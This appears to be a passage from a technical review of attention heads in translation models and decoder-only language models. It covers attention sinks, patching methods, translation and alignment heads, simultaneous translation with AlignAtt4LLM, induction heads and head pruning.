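| Special tokens, mainly the end marker | 78.1% | 86.6% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| Punctuation | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Language tags | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Content (all other tokens) | 16.5% | 9.4% | 13.3% | 9.2% |

A smaller test with German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi gave similar results, with 17% to 20% of the attention on content tokens. Elsewhere, the paper reports that language tags receive 40% to 45% of the attention and content tokens 30% to 35%, which contradicts the table.

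If four fifths of the attention goes to one token, an average over heads mostly describes that token. Mutisya and Mugane correct for this by removing everything except content tokens and rescaling the remaining weights:

$$a^{*}=\frac{a\odot m}{\sum_i a_i m_i}$$

The vector $a$ holds the attention weights, $m$ is 1 for content tokens and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies them position by position. Suppose the end marker gets 0.85, the full stop 0.03, the language tag 0.02, "cats" 0.07, "slept" 0.02 and "The" 0.01. The weights of the three words sum to 0.10, and dividing by this sum gives filtered weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

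Filtering raises a similarity score from 36.7% to 70.7% when the decoder receives the reference translation as input, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when the decoder continues from its own output. The gap between the two conditions grows from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points.

Each of these scores is the cosine similarity between a sentence's average attention and a perfectly even distribution, so it measures how widely attention is spread, not word alignment. Removing one dominant token will normally raise it. In the example with the cats, the score for the same model rises from 0.48 over six tokens to 0.79 over three words. Mutisya and Mugane describe attention as more diffuse when the decoder continues from its own output, but the score is lower in that condition, which means attention was more concentrated.

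Their comparison of languages needs similar caution. They report that filtering reveals a "Somali paradox", in which attention is both unusually spread out and unusually local, and they connect it to Somali word order. Their evidence for the spread is an average entropy of 6.89 bits, against 6.50 to 6.80 for the other languages. But the English sentences average 22.4 tokens, and attention over 22 tokens has an entropy of at most about 4.5 bits, so the reported values cannot be the entropy of attention at a single step.

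The finding that the end marker dominates the averages is more convincing because it agrees with the earlier German–English studies. But Mutisya and Mugane did not measure the length of the marker's value vectors, so their results can't show whether it also works as an off switch in NLLB-200.

Filtering can exaggerate the importance of an individual head, a problem that norms avoid. A head that puts 0.99 of its attention on the end marker and 0.01 on "cats" has a weight of 1 on "cats" after filtering, so it looks like a perfect alignment head even if it contributes almost nothing to the translation. Mutisya and Mugane recommend reporting raw and filtered results side by side, which would at least make such heads easy to spot.

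## Heads that carry translation in decoder-only models

Llama-2-7B, a decoder-only language model from 2023, has 1,024 heads, none of them reserved for the source sentence. In 2025 and 2026, four groups searched models like this for the heads that matter for translation. Three measured or estimated how changing a head's output affects the translation. The fourth used attention patterns to identify candidate heads, then tested them by ablation. Each group found a small set of heads, but the sets differed.

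### Patching a head in one prompt

In the prompt "dog → Hund, house → Haus, water →", the examples are translations from English to German, so the correct continuation is "Wasser". A corrupted version, "dog → chien, house → casa, water →", keeps the English words but translates the examples into different languages. This prompt gives little indication that the next word should be German, so the model might assign "Wasser" a probability of only 0.02.

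Activation patching tests whether a particular head carries the missing information:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of "Wasser".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and record the new probability.

If the probability rises to 0.30, the head's score is log 0.30 − log 0.02, or about 2.7. In general,

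$$\Delta_h=\log p\left(y\mid\tilde{c},\,a_h(\tilde{c})\leftarrow a_h(c)\right)-\log p(y\mid\tilde{c})$$

where $c$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{c}$ the corrupted one, $a_h$ the head's output and $y$ the right token. The logarithm makes the score depend on the ratio of the probabilities, which is 15 here. A rise from 0.60 to 0.88 is just as many percentage points but scores only 0.38.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits which heads the experiment can find. Both prompts above end with "water", so a head that passes on the meaning of "water" gives about the same output in both and scores close to zero, however much the translation depends on it.

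Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting the corrupted output into the clean run and looking for a fall in probability. The two methods can give different results for duplicate heads. If either of two heads can make the model write German, restoring one in the corrupted run brings "Wasser" back, so both score highly, but corrupting one in the clean run changes little because the other still works.

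A head affects the prediction directly, through the residual connection, and also indirectly, through later heads and feed-forward networks. Activation patching measures the total effect, while path patching measures one route at a time. To isolate the direct route, researchers patch the head but hold all the later components at the outputs they had before the patch. If the total effect is 2.7 and the direct effect is 0.7, most of the effect passes through later components. (The parts needn't add up exactly, since the later operations are nonlinear.)

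### Heads for translating single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, used path patching to study single-word translation. (This is a different group from the one that studied cross-attention heads in a multilingual Transformer.) In the final version of the paper, they patched only part of each component's output, because replacing all of it also replaces information unrelated to translation.

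A machine-written summary, Papernotes' *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, describes the procedure. The researchers compare a component's outputs on prompts $X_+$ that call for a translation and prompts $X_-$ that do not. They then separate the differences that are general to translation from those that are peculiar to the data set. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the translation part, the patched output is

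$$\tilde{a}=WW^{T}a(X_-)+(I-WW^{T})\,a(X_+)$$

The first term takes the translation part from the prompt without translation, and the second keeps everything else from the translation prompt. For example, suppose a head outputs two numbers and only the first concerns translation. If the outputs are (3, 1) on the translation prompt and (0.5, 4) on the other prompt, the patched output is (0.5, 1).

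Patching only part of a head's output is more precise than patching all of it, but it can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that such a patch can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a head outputs (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another. No later component uses the first number, while the second would affect the prediction if it were not 0. Swapping the whole outputs therefore changes nothing. But patching the first output with the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1) produces (0, −1). The second number now has a value that neither prompt produces, which changes the prediction and makes the head wrongly appear important.

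Removing whole heads avoids this problem. According to Papernotes, removing the crucial heads one by one cut word translation accuracy from 90% to below 30%, while removing random heads changed it by less than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the heads were crucial for translation, and they sort these heads into three roles. Source heads attend to the word that needs translating, indicator heads attend to words that signal the task, such as "Chinese:", and positional heads track positions. Only the positional role resembles one from the 2019 encoder study. Feed-forward networks then combine the information into a representation closest to English, before the model produces the target word. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 70% of their crucial heads.

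Zhang and colleagues trained only the crucial heads on human translations to test whether these heads also matter for whole sentences. Training 64 heads worked about as well as training the whole model. In Llama-2-7B, 64 heads hold about 134 million weights, or 2% of the total. The table gives BLEU scores for Llama-2-7B from an earlier version of the paper.

| Part of the model trained | Chinese–English | German–English | English–Chinese | English–German |
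|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 24.8 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Whole model | 20.4 | 35.4 | 30.3 | 27.9 |
| Crucial heads | 21.3 | 37.1 | 30.7 | 27.6 |
| Random components | 16.9 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 22.7 |

In the last row, training random components produced about two thirds of the gain from training the crucial ones in three of the four directions, so much of the benefit came from training on translations, whichever components were trained. The choice of heads accounted for most of the gain only from Chinese into English, where training just the top eight heads gave 18.7, more than half of the full gain.

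Training the crucial heads also preserved the model's general knowledge. Its score on the MMLU test was 46.2%, compared with 45.9% before, whereas training the whole model to translate out of English lowered the score to 40.2%. But training random components gave a similar score (46.1%), so this shows only that training a small part of a model does little harm to its other abilities. The crucial heads may still contribute to tasks other than translation.

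### Heads that find the source word

In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in language models that do what alignment heads do in cross-attention. The published abstract describes the findings without numbers, so the numbers here come from another machine-written summary, Papernotes' *Token Alignment Heads*.

The language model GPT-4o first labelled which source token each target token translates. Liu and colleagues kept the labels with a confidence above 0.9. While a model translated, they then counted how often each head's largest attention weight fell on the labelled source token:

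$$\mathrm{TS}_h=\frac{g_h}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of target tokens with a labelled source token, and $g_h$ is the number of those for which head $h$ pointed to the labelled source token. A head that is right for 6 out of 40 tokens scores 0.15. Any head with an average score above 0.1 counts as a token alignment head.

This threshold is low, since a head can miss nine times out of ten and still qualify. The best cross-attention head in the multilingual encoder-decoder model found the source of the next word 83% of the time, counting only content words. But a head in a language model can attend to everything earlier in the prompt, and a random guess among 50 tokens is right only 2% of the time.

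Attention sinks may also lower the scores. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token of the prompt and 0.3 on the right source token, no hit is counted, even if the first token contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Measuring the length of the vector each token contributes, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for translation models, would help.

Relying on a language model for the labels seems to be a smaller problem. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly scores heads for linking retrieved text to its counterpart in another language, and compares two language models as aligners. Both aligners gave the same top 50 heads for English, and their top 50 for Chinese shared 48 heads.

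Liu and colleagues found token alignment heads in every model they studied, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. These heads made up less than 8% of the total, with almost none in the first or last few layers. Different language pairs mostly used the same heads. The researchers measured the overlap between two pairs' sets of heads with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the index was usually above 0.8, which means the two language pairs shared at least 18 of the 20.

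Masking the top heads lowered BLEU by more than 17 points in the worst case, while masking other heads at random had almost no effect. When Liu and colleagues masked the top 30 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, the model copied the English sentence word for word. So the model doesn't need these heads for copying text, which would be the most obvious other role for them.

They also followed the heads through the training of an 8-billion-parameter model:

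| Training steps | Share of heads that align tokens |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | about 8% |
| 10,000 to 64,000 | about 5% |
| 952,000 | 2.6% |

During the first 8,000 steps, the model's score on chrF++, which measures how much a translation's characters and short word sequences overlap with a reference, rose from 12.58 to 45.77. The timing fits the idea that translation depends on these heads, but is weak evidence by itself because a language model acquires many abilities in this period. More than 80% of the final set of heads was already in place in the middle period, so the later decline doesn't mean that new heads replaced the old ones.

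### Separate heads for the language and the meaning

To translate a sentence, a model has to write in the target language and preserve the source's meaning. Some earlier evidence suggested that language models handle these two tasks separately. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues moved internal vectors from one word-translation prompt to another in Llama-2 and found that the model encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept it has to translate.

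Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, traced the two parts to individual heads and moved from single words to sentences. They studied Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, translating between English and ten other languages in both directions. The clean prompt contained five example translations and a new sentence, without any instruction, and they corrupted it in two ways:

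- To remove the target language, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. The heads that best restored the right prediction are the language heads.
- To remove the correspondence in meaning, they replaced the example translations with random sentences in the right language. The heads that best restored the prediction here are the translation heads.

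With whole sentences, researchers also have to decide which token to measure. Lasnier and colleagues gave the model the reference translation up to each position $i$ and compared its predictions under the two prompts. They then chose the position where the predictions differed most:

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(\cdot\mid c,y_{<i})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\tilde{c},y_{<i})\right)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $y_{<i}$ is the translation before position $i$. The choice of token mattered little. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the first token identified the same top two language heads, which makes sense because the first word usually reveals the language.

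Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had a clearly larger effect than the rest, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. The top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had a Jaccard index of 0.13, meaning that about 23% of each set overlapped with the other. Lasnier and colleagues reasonably call the sets mostly disjoint, though two random sets of this size would share only 5% of their heads, so the two functions are not completely independent.

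#### Replacing the instruction

Lasnier and colleagues then tested whether the heads' outputs are enough to make a model translate. They gave it a bare sentence, with no examples or instruction, and added a steering vector for each chosen head while the model wrote:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\bar{a}_h W^{O}_h$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal vector at the head's layer, $\bar{a}_h$ is the head's average output over many clean prompts, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, normally 1. Steering about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads gave translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction. Steering only one group worked poorly.

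The steering vectors for translation heads worked almost as well when they came from a different language direction, but those for language heads depended on the target language. When the researchers converted the top language head's vector for French into vocabulary tokens, the list included "French", "Québec" and "France". For Swahili it included "Tanzania" and "Kenya", and for Portuguese "Brazil" and "soccer". So the vector seems to represent both the language and associations with the places where people speak it.

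Because $\bar{a}_h$ is an average over many sentences, it can't contain the meaning of the sentence that the model is translating. The translation heads' vectors can at most steer the model towards writing an equivalent of the source, and other components have to determine the actual words.

#### Translating into and out of English

Steering shows that the heads' outputs are enough to start a translation. To test whether they are also necessary, Lasnier and colleagues set them to zero while explicitly instructing the model to translate. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing as few as 1% of these heads damaged translation far more than removing the same number of random heads, but the damage depended on the translation direction.

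| Direction | Without language heads | Without translation heads |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English | Quality collapses, and the model mixes languages within a sentence | Quality declines gradually, and the model often repeats the source |
| Into English | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English | Quality falls drastically, and the output stays in English |

Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that is mostly English. The model writes English by default, so it needs a signal from the language heads to write Hindi but not to write English. Removing 1% of the language heads was enough to stop the model from reliably producing the target language.

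This explains the column for language heads well, but not why translation heads matter more for translation into English. The reason may be that a prompt with an English source and a foreign target language gives the model more clues about what to do. Running the same test on a model trained mostly on Chinese would show whether the pattern depends on the model's default language.

The repeated source sentences also weaken one argument about token alignment heads. Liu and colleagues' models copied the source after losing one set of heads, and Lasnier and colleagues' model often did so after losing a different set. Language models therefore seem to copy the source when translation fails, whatever the cause, so copying doesn't reveal what the missing heads did.

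### Heads that 56 directions have in common

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, changed the source sentence instead of the examples. They keep a reference translation $r$ fixed and compare its probability after the right source sentence and after an unrelated one:

$$M=\log\pi(r\mid p_{\mathrm{orig}})-\log\pi(r\mid p_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the whole translation, $p_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the prompt with the matching source, and $p_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the prompt with the wrong one. If "Die Katzen schliefen" has a log-probability of −4 after "The cats slept" and −30 after "The train was late", then $M$ is 26.

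A head's effect is the change in $M$ when its output switches from its value on the wrong source to its value on the right one. Patching every head separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(z)=\nabla_zM\cdot(z_{\mathrm{orig}}-z_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

This is close to the gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning, but it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two outputs of the head instead of by the output itself. Both scores have the same weakness with large changes.

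Brinton and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, using 100 examples for each of the 56 translation directions between eight languages. The top heads are in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and layers 15 to 20 of Aya. Some of Llama's top heads rank in the top 20 for all 56 directions and nearly always push the prediction the same way. The effects of Llama's top ten heads were 5.2 times as large as in a control where neither source sentence matched the translation. They were also much larger than in a control where the "translation" was a copy of the source, so these are not general copying heads.

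For each target language, Brinton and colleagues then ablated the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation, replacing each head's output with its average over translation prompts. BLEU fell for all eight target languages in both models. Ablating ten random heads in the same layers caused roughly half that drop, so only part of the damage is specific to the selected heads.

Brinton and colleagues also ablated these heads while the models answered multiple-choice questions from GlobalMMLU, a knowledge test in many languages. This reduced the models' ability to distinguish the right answer from a wrong one more than ablating random heads did. The researchers take this as evidence that models translate by reusing mechanisms from ordinary language modelling.

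Ablation had a smaller effect on a third test, MultiBLiMP, which measures whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Brinton and colleagues accept in a footnote that the heads "are not completely task-agnostic". Their claim elsewhere in the paper that the heads strongly affect a model's ability to produce grammatical text is stronger than this result supports.

### Why the lists of heads differ

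Lasnier and colleagues compared the heads they identified with those from earlier studies. For translation from English into Chinese with Llama-2-7B, they classified four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads as language heads. They ranked Zhang and colleagues' eighth-ranked head third among translation heads. But the top head on the earlier list, head 8 in the last layer, had a score close to zero.

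A 2024 study by Wang and colleagues patched whole reference sentences, and three of its top five heads are also among Lasnier and colleagues' top five translation heads for the same direction. But Lasnier and colleagues' list includes none of the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues found in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the two studies' different aims, and the differences between their measures could account for it.

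| Study | What the measure compares | Where it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | prompts with and without a signal to translate | the prediction of a single word |
| Liu and colleagues | a head's largest attention weight and the labelled source token | every labelled target token |
| Lasnier and colleagues | examples in the right language or mixed ones, and correct or random example translations | one chosen position in the sentence |
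| Brinton and colleagues | the right source sentence and an unrelated one | the last token before the translation |

Zhang and colleagues altered the instruction or removed the name of the target language. This method is more likely to find heads that respond to the target language, which is why so many of the heads they found are language heads in the later study.

The top head's disappearance is harder to explain. This head may write information about the particular word being translated. Lasnier and colleagues patch in an average over many prompts with different words, which would cancel most of that information. This explanation is plausible for a head in the last layer, which can influence the prediction only directly or through one remaining feed-forward network, but neither group tested it. The direction of patching could also matter, since the final version of Zhang and colleagues'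 method disrupts a working translation prompt, while Lasnier and colleagues repair a corrupted one.

Lasnier and colleagues' measure barely detects token alignment heads, for two reasons. First, the sentence to be translated is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that fetches the word "cats" can do so in both. Second, even if the corrupted examples make the head less active, the patch inserts the average of hundreds of its outputs. Since the head passes on a different word for each sentence, such as "cats" or "train", that average doesn't represent any particular one.

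Both studies can be right even though the heads they found don't overlap. Lasnier and colleagues found heads that specify the task, while Liu and colleagues found heads that locate the words needed to perform it. Translation needs both, so removing either group can cause it to collapse.

Brinton and colleagues changed the source sentence, so their measure can detect heads that carry its content. But they patched only the last token before the translation begins. An alignment head that finds the source of the tenth target word acts several tokens later, after the measurement. Their list probably favours heads that help with the first words or that summarise the whole sentence. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, as Liu and colleagues did, so comparing the two lists would be easy.

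### Whether the heads are specific to translation

All four studies find that the same heads serve many language pairs. Whether those heads also serve tasks other than translation is disputed.

Some of the evidence for the interlingua hypothesis concerns only the first question. Brinton and colleagues tried to predict the BLEU score $t_{ST}$ for translation from language $S$ into language $T$ from the model's performance in each language separately:

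$$t_{ST}=\beta_S l_S+\beta_T l_T+\beta_0$$

When performance $l$ was measured as accuracy on GlobalMMLU, this explained 73.9% of the variation in Llama's scores. Adding a term for the interaction between the two languages raised the figure only to 74.1%. This is good evidence against separate mechanisms for each language pair, but a set of heads that only translated, and served every pair equally, would produce the same result.

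Their training experiment is more relevant. After training on text that was 80% Xhosa and contained no aligned translations, Llama's score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.81. Training on Xhosa–English sentence pairs raised it to 24.88. A smaller Aya model gained 3.18 points from the unaligned text and 4.34 from the sentence pairs. A model can therefore get much better at translating from a language just by learning that language better. However, both models could already translate before this training, so any translation-specific heads were already in place and may only have received better input.

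The main evidence that these heads are specific to translation comes from ablation. Liu and colleagues report that removing token alignment heads harms translation disproportionately and has varied effects on other multilingual tasks. According to Papernotes, removing them lowers translation scores by more than 25 chrF++ points and scores on multilingual versions of the HellaSwag and ARC question sets by up to about 10 points. It has very little effect on XNLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, or XCOPA, which tests whether one causes another. Removing random heads often did more harm on these two tests.

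Both groups found that removing heads important for translation harms question answering in other languages, since ARC, like GlobalMMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions. They differ mostly in emphasis: Brinton and colleagues stress that the harm extends beyond translation, while Liu and colleagues stress that translation suffers much more. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because Brinton and colleagues measured a difference in log-probabilities on the questions rather than the share of correct answers.

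Liu and colleagues' other argument is based on training data. They scored each piece of multilingual text by how much the model's loss rose when they masked the top 20 alignment heads. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving the highest-scoring 1.3% of this text out of training lowered the translation score from 43.87 to 41.33 chrF++, and including it three times raised the score to 46.68. Results on other multilingual tasks hardly changed. But the text that depends most on alignment heads probably contains translations, so it would be expected to help translation more than other tasks, whether or not the heads have other uses.

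Language heads are unlikely to be specific to translation, because a model also has to override its English default when it answers a question in Hindi. *Focusing on Language* reports heads specific to particular languages in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using a measure of general multilingual ability. The heads in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* also connect text across languages in tasks other than translation.

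The token alignment heads are therefore the strongest candidates for being specific to translation. Even they seem to be only partly specialised, since some question answering gets worse without them. A plausible reason is that a model also has to match words across languages when it answers in Hindi but reasons partly in a representation close to English.

The fall in GlobalMMLU performance has another possible explanation. Brinton and colleagues describe replacing each head's output with its average over translation prompts, and Lasnier and colleagues used similar averages to make a model translate without an instruction. If Brinton and colleagues inserted the same averages while the model answered questions, they may have pushed it towards translating the question. The fall would then be weak evidence of what the heads normally do in question answering. Random heads would not be a sufficient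 control, because their averages carry less of this translation signal. Repeating the test with the heads set to zero, or with averages taken from the questions themselves, would show whether the translation averages caused the fall.

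## How the two kinds of model compare

### One set of heads for every job

Without cross-attention, a decoder-only model has to use its self-attention heads to attend to the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far. The same head might attend to a source word when the model predicts one token and to the translation so far when it predicts the next.

Some heads in a language model also have to identify the task, which a model trained for a single language pair never needs to do. Nam and colleagues tested whether these heads are separate from the ones that carry out the task. They used six simple tasks, including translating English words into French, and gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model either ten examples of each task or an instruction with one example. They fitted gates on five of the tasks so that the model failed with the ten examples but still worked with the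 instruction. Accuracy with ten examples also dropped to zero on the held-out sixth task. When translation was the held-out task, the model could still mostly do it from an instruction. Gates fitted for the opposite purpose made the model fail with the instruction but still work with the ten examples.

So the model can still find the French word after losing the heads it needs for one way of recognising the task. This complicates any comparison, because some of the heads that matter for translation in a language model help it recognise the task, which a bilingual encoder-decoder model doesn't need to do.

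### Simultaneous translation without cross-attention

Simultaneous translation is a practical test of whether self-attention can replace cross-attention as a source of word alignments. The system has to start translating before the speaker has finished, so it needs a rule for when to write and when to wait. AlignAtt, a method from 2023, takes this rule from cross-attention. The system writes a token if the model's attention falls on speech that has already arrived, and waits if it falls on anything later. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, adapted the method to Gemma-4 E4B, a decoder-only model, for a competition on translating English talks. Their system repeats four steps each time a new piece of audio arrives:

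1. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio and estimates when each word ended.
2. Gemma receives the transcript and the translation so far, and drafts up to 16 more tokens.
3. For each draft token, the system combines the attention of eight selected heads and finds the source word with the highest value.
4. The system goes through the draft from left to right, stops at the first token whose source word is not yet available, and outputs the complete words before it.

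If $N$ source words are available and $\hat{s}_t$ is the number of the source word for draft token $t$, the system stops when

$$\hat{s}_t\geq N+1$$

Suppose the speaker has finished "The cats", and the transcript also contains a provisional "slept". Gemma drafts "Die Katzen schliefen", and attention peaks at source words 1, 2 and 3. With $N=2$, the system writes "Die Katzen" and discards "schliefen" until more audio arrives.

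To choose the heads, Fuxa and Macháček had GPT-5-mini label word alignments in translated text. They scored each of Gemma's 336 heads with the measure Liu and colleagues used for token alignment heads, and kept the top eight for each language pair. Together, the eight pointed to the right source word for 90% to 93% of labelled tokens, compared with 66% to 68% for all 336 heads.

On 78 test prompts, only about 17% of the selected heads' attention fell on the source sentence, with 9% going to source tokens that were available and 8% to source tokens that were not. Another 81% went to the rest of the prompt, which includes the instructions and the translation so far, and 2% went to the draft itself. The source's share can be this low because the softmax in a decoder-only model also covers tokens outside the source. If the exponentials of a head's scores add up to 17 for the source tokens and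 83 for everything else, the source gets 17% of the attention. In cross-attention, the softmax would cover only the source tokens, so the source would get 100%.

The low share does little harm, because the stopping rule depends only on which source word gets the most attention. The share is also low in the encoder-decoder model NLLB-200, where attention sinks left only 9% to 17% of cross-attention for content tokens.

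The table compares the system with the baseline that the competition organisers supplied. The delay is the average lag behind the speaker in seconds, excluding computing time. The last column gives the score when the same recogniser and translation model have the complete recording from the start.

| Target language and setting | Baseline BLEU | Baseline delay | AlignAtt4LLM BLEU | AlignAtt4LLM delay | BLEU with the complete recording |
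|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, fast | 22.35 | 1.81 | 28.76 | 2.00 | 38.57 |
| German, slow | 26.31 | 2.63 | 32.63 | 3.53 | 38.57 |
| Italian, fast | 30.63 | 1.76 | 40.10 | 1.98 | 49.88 |
| Italian, slow | 37.28 | 3.30 | 44.46 | 3.48 | 49.88 |
| Chinese, fast | 40.85 | 1.91 | 36.01 | 1.95 | 48.53 |
| Chinese, slow | 43.85 | 3.48 | 39.86 | 3.27 | 48.53 |

For German and Italian, the fast version of AlignAtt4LLM beat even the slow baseline. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the translation model also differed. For Chinese, the system did worse than the baseline on BLEU and on XCOMET, a neural metric.

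Fuxa and Macháček attribute the problem partly to Gemma's weaker Chinese. However, the same models scored well above the baseline when given the complete recording. In the slow setting, working live lowered the score by 8.7 points for Chinese, compared with 5.9 for German and 5.4 for Italian, so the stopping rule or the live transcript probably accounts for some of the problem.

Selecting heads mattered less than the alignment scores suggest. In a separate German test, using all 336 heads gave an XCOMET score of 0.885, compared with 0.879 for the top eight. The main benefit of the smaller set was a delay shorter by 0.10 seconds, or by 0.18 seconds with computing time included. The system reads the heads' attention without changing it, so its success is good evidence that a decoder-only model's self-attention contains usable alignments, but it doesn't show that translation depends on such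 heads. The evidence for that comes from the ablations by Liu and colleagues.

### Previous-token heads and induction

Both kinds of model have heads that attend to the previous token. These heads were among the most important in the 2019 translation encoders, but it is unclear what the later layers did with their output. Researchers have found at least one way that language models use the output of such heads.

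Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads can work together to continue a pattern. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, for example "Anna Schmidt" and then "Anna". The model can predict B, "Schmidt", in two steps:

1. At the position of "Schmidt", a previous-token head copies in information about "Anna". The vector there now records which token came before.
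2. At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer attends to the position whose previous token was "Anna". It finds "Schmidt" and raises the probability of that token.

The head in the second step is an induction head. It needs the previous-token head because the positions of B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. That is why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes such a pair in GPT-2, where head 11 in layer 4 supplies the information to head 5 in layer 5.

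Olsson and colleagues also found an induction head that translates, in layer 7 of a 40-layer language model. They gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model processed the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next, such as "temple" just before "Tempel". A cross-attention head does the same when it aligns the next word. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the induction head put 85% of its attention on the right token, but its score for copying that token was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies text literally. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process the head's output further, and they call the example anecdotal.

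A single head may not typically do both jobs. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* compares heads that retrieve text within a language with those that retrieve it across languages. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only two of the top 15 heads were the same for English, German and Swahili, although the overlap rose to about half among the top 50.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated the two-step mechanism in an encoder-decoder translation model, although these models have the necessary parts. A previous-token head in the encoder could add information about "The" to the vector for "cats". After the decoder writes "Die", a cross-attention head could use that information to attend to "cats". Raganato and colleagues' ablations fit this idea, since removing the previous-token heads did more damage than removing any other pattern. But those heads may only provide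 local context, and attending to the next source word would often fail when the two languages order words differently. A direct test would be to switch off the encoder's previous-token heads and check whether cross-attention still finds the next source word.

### Removing heads from large language models

Much of the research on head pruning concerns small Transformers and BERT. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) ran the largest early test on a decoder-only model in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. They pruned OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads, using the same greedy pruning by gradient score as Michel and colleagues, without retraining. Average accuracy on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, barely changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads, but they could remove only about 20% of the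 feed-forward networks with similarly little loss. Removing that many of both at once lowered average accuracy by 5 percentage points when the prompt contained no examples.

Translation models tolerated much less pruning without retraining. The 2019 model could lose about 20% of its heads. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, could remove about 30% of either the encoder heads or the cross-attention heads from a larger multilingual model. (This is a different group from the one that developed the trainable gate.)

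| Model | Heads open to removal | Share removed without retraining | How the researchers measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French Transformer | 288 | about 20% | BLEU |
| Multilingual translation encoder | 96 | about 30% | BLEU |
| Cross-attention in the same multilingual model | 48 | about 30% | BLEU |
| OPT-66B | 4,608 | about 70% | accuracy on 14 tasks, none of them translation |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 61% | perplexity |

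These results do not show that decoder-only models need their heads less. After losing 70% of its heads, OPT-66B still had about 1,380, almost five times as many as the whole English–French model. The tasks were also easier in one respect, since most of them require choosing between given answers, whereas a translation model has to generate every word. Nam and colleagues' results for Llama models support this explanation. On average, 63% of heads were irrelevant to syntax problems but only 39% to mathematics, where the model has to write out a longer solution.

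Which 70% of heads can be removed also depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task. When they pruned by the ranking from a reading task, accuracy on two commonsense tasks held up until half the heads were gone, but had fallen sharply by the time 70% were gone. Still, the tasks shared many important heads. The top 30% of heads for the reading task overlapped with those for the two commonsense tasks by 71% and 76%, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

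The GPT-2-XL figures come from *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury, 2026). Removing 729 heads improved perplexity by 0.92, but on the same benchmark used to identify those heads as redundant, so the improvement may not carry over to other text. The removal also reduced the number of memorised training passages the model reproduced by 91.5%, so heads that looked redundant by perplexity had helped the model reproduce those passages. Losing this ability may be good for privacy, but a translation model could lose the ability to handle rare names in the same way.

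The two kinds of model also seem to differ in which layers can lose heads. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) proposes removing heads from a language model's upper layers and rescaling the vectors to compensate. It reports better text generation than with earlier methods. In Michel and colleagues' translation model, by contrast, pruning the last layer's cross-attention did by far the most damage. A language model may have collected most of what it needs from the prompt before its upper layers. But the alignment heads that Fuxa and Macháček selected in Gemma were in fairly late layers, so pruning upper layers could be riskier for translation than for other tasks.

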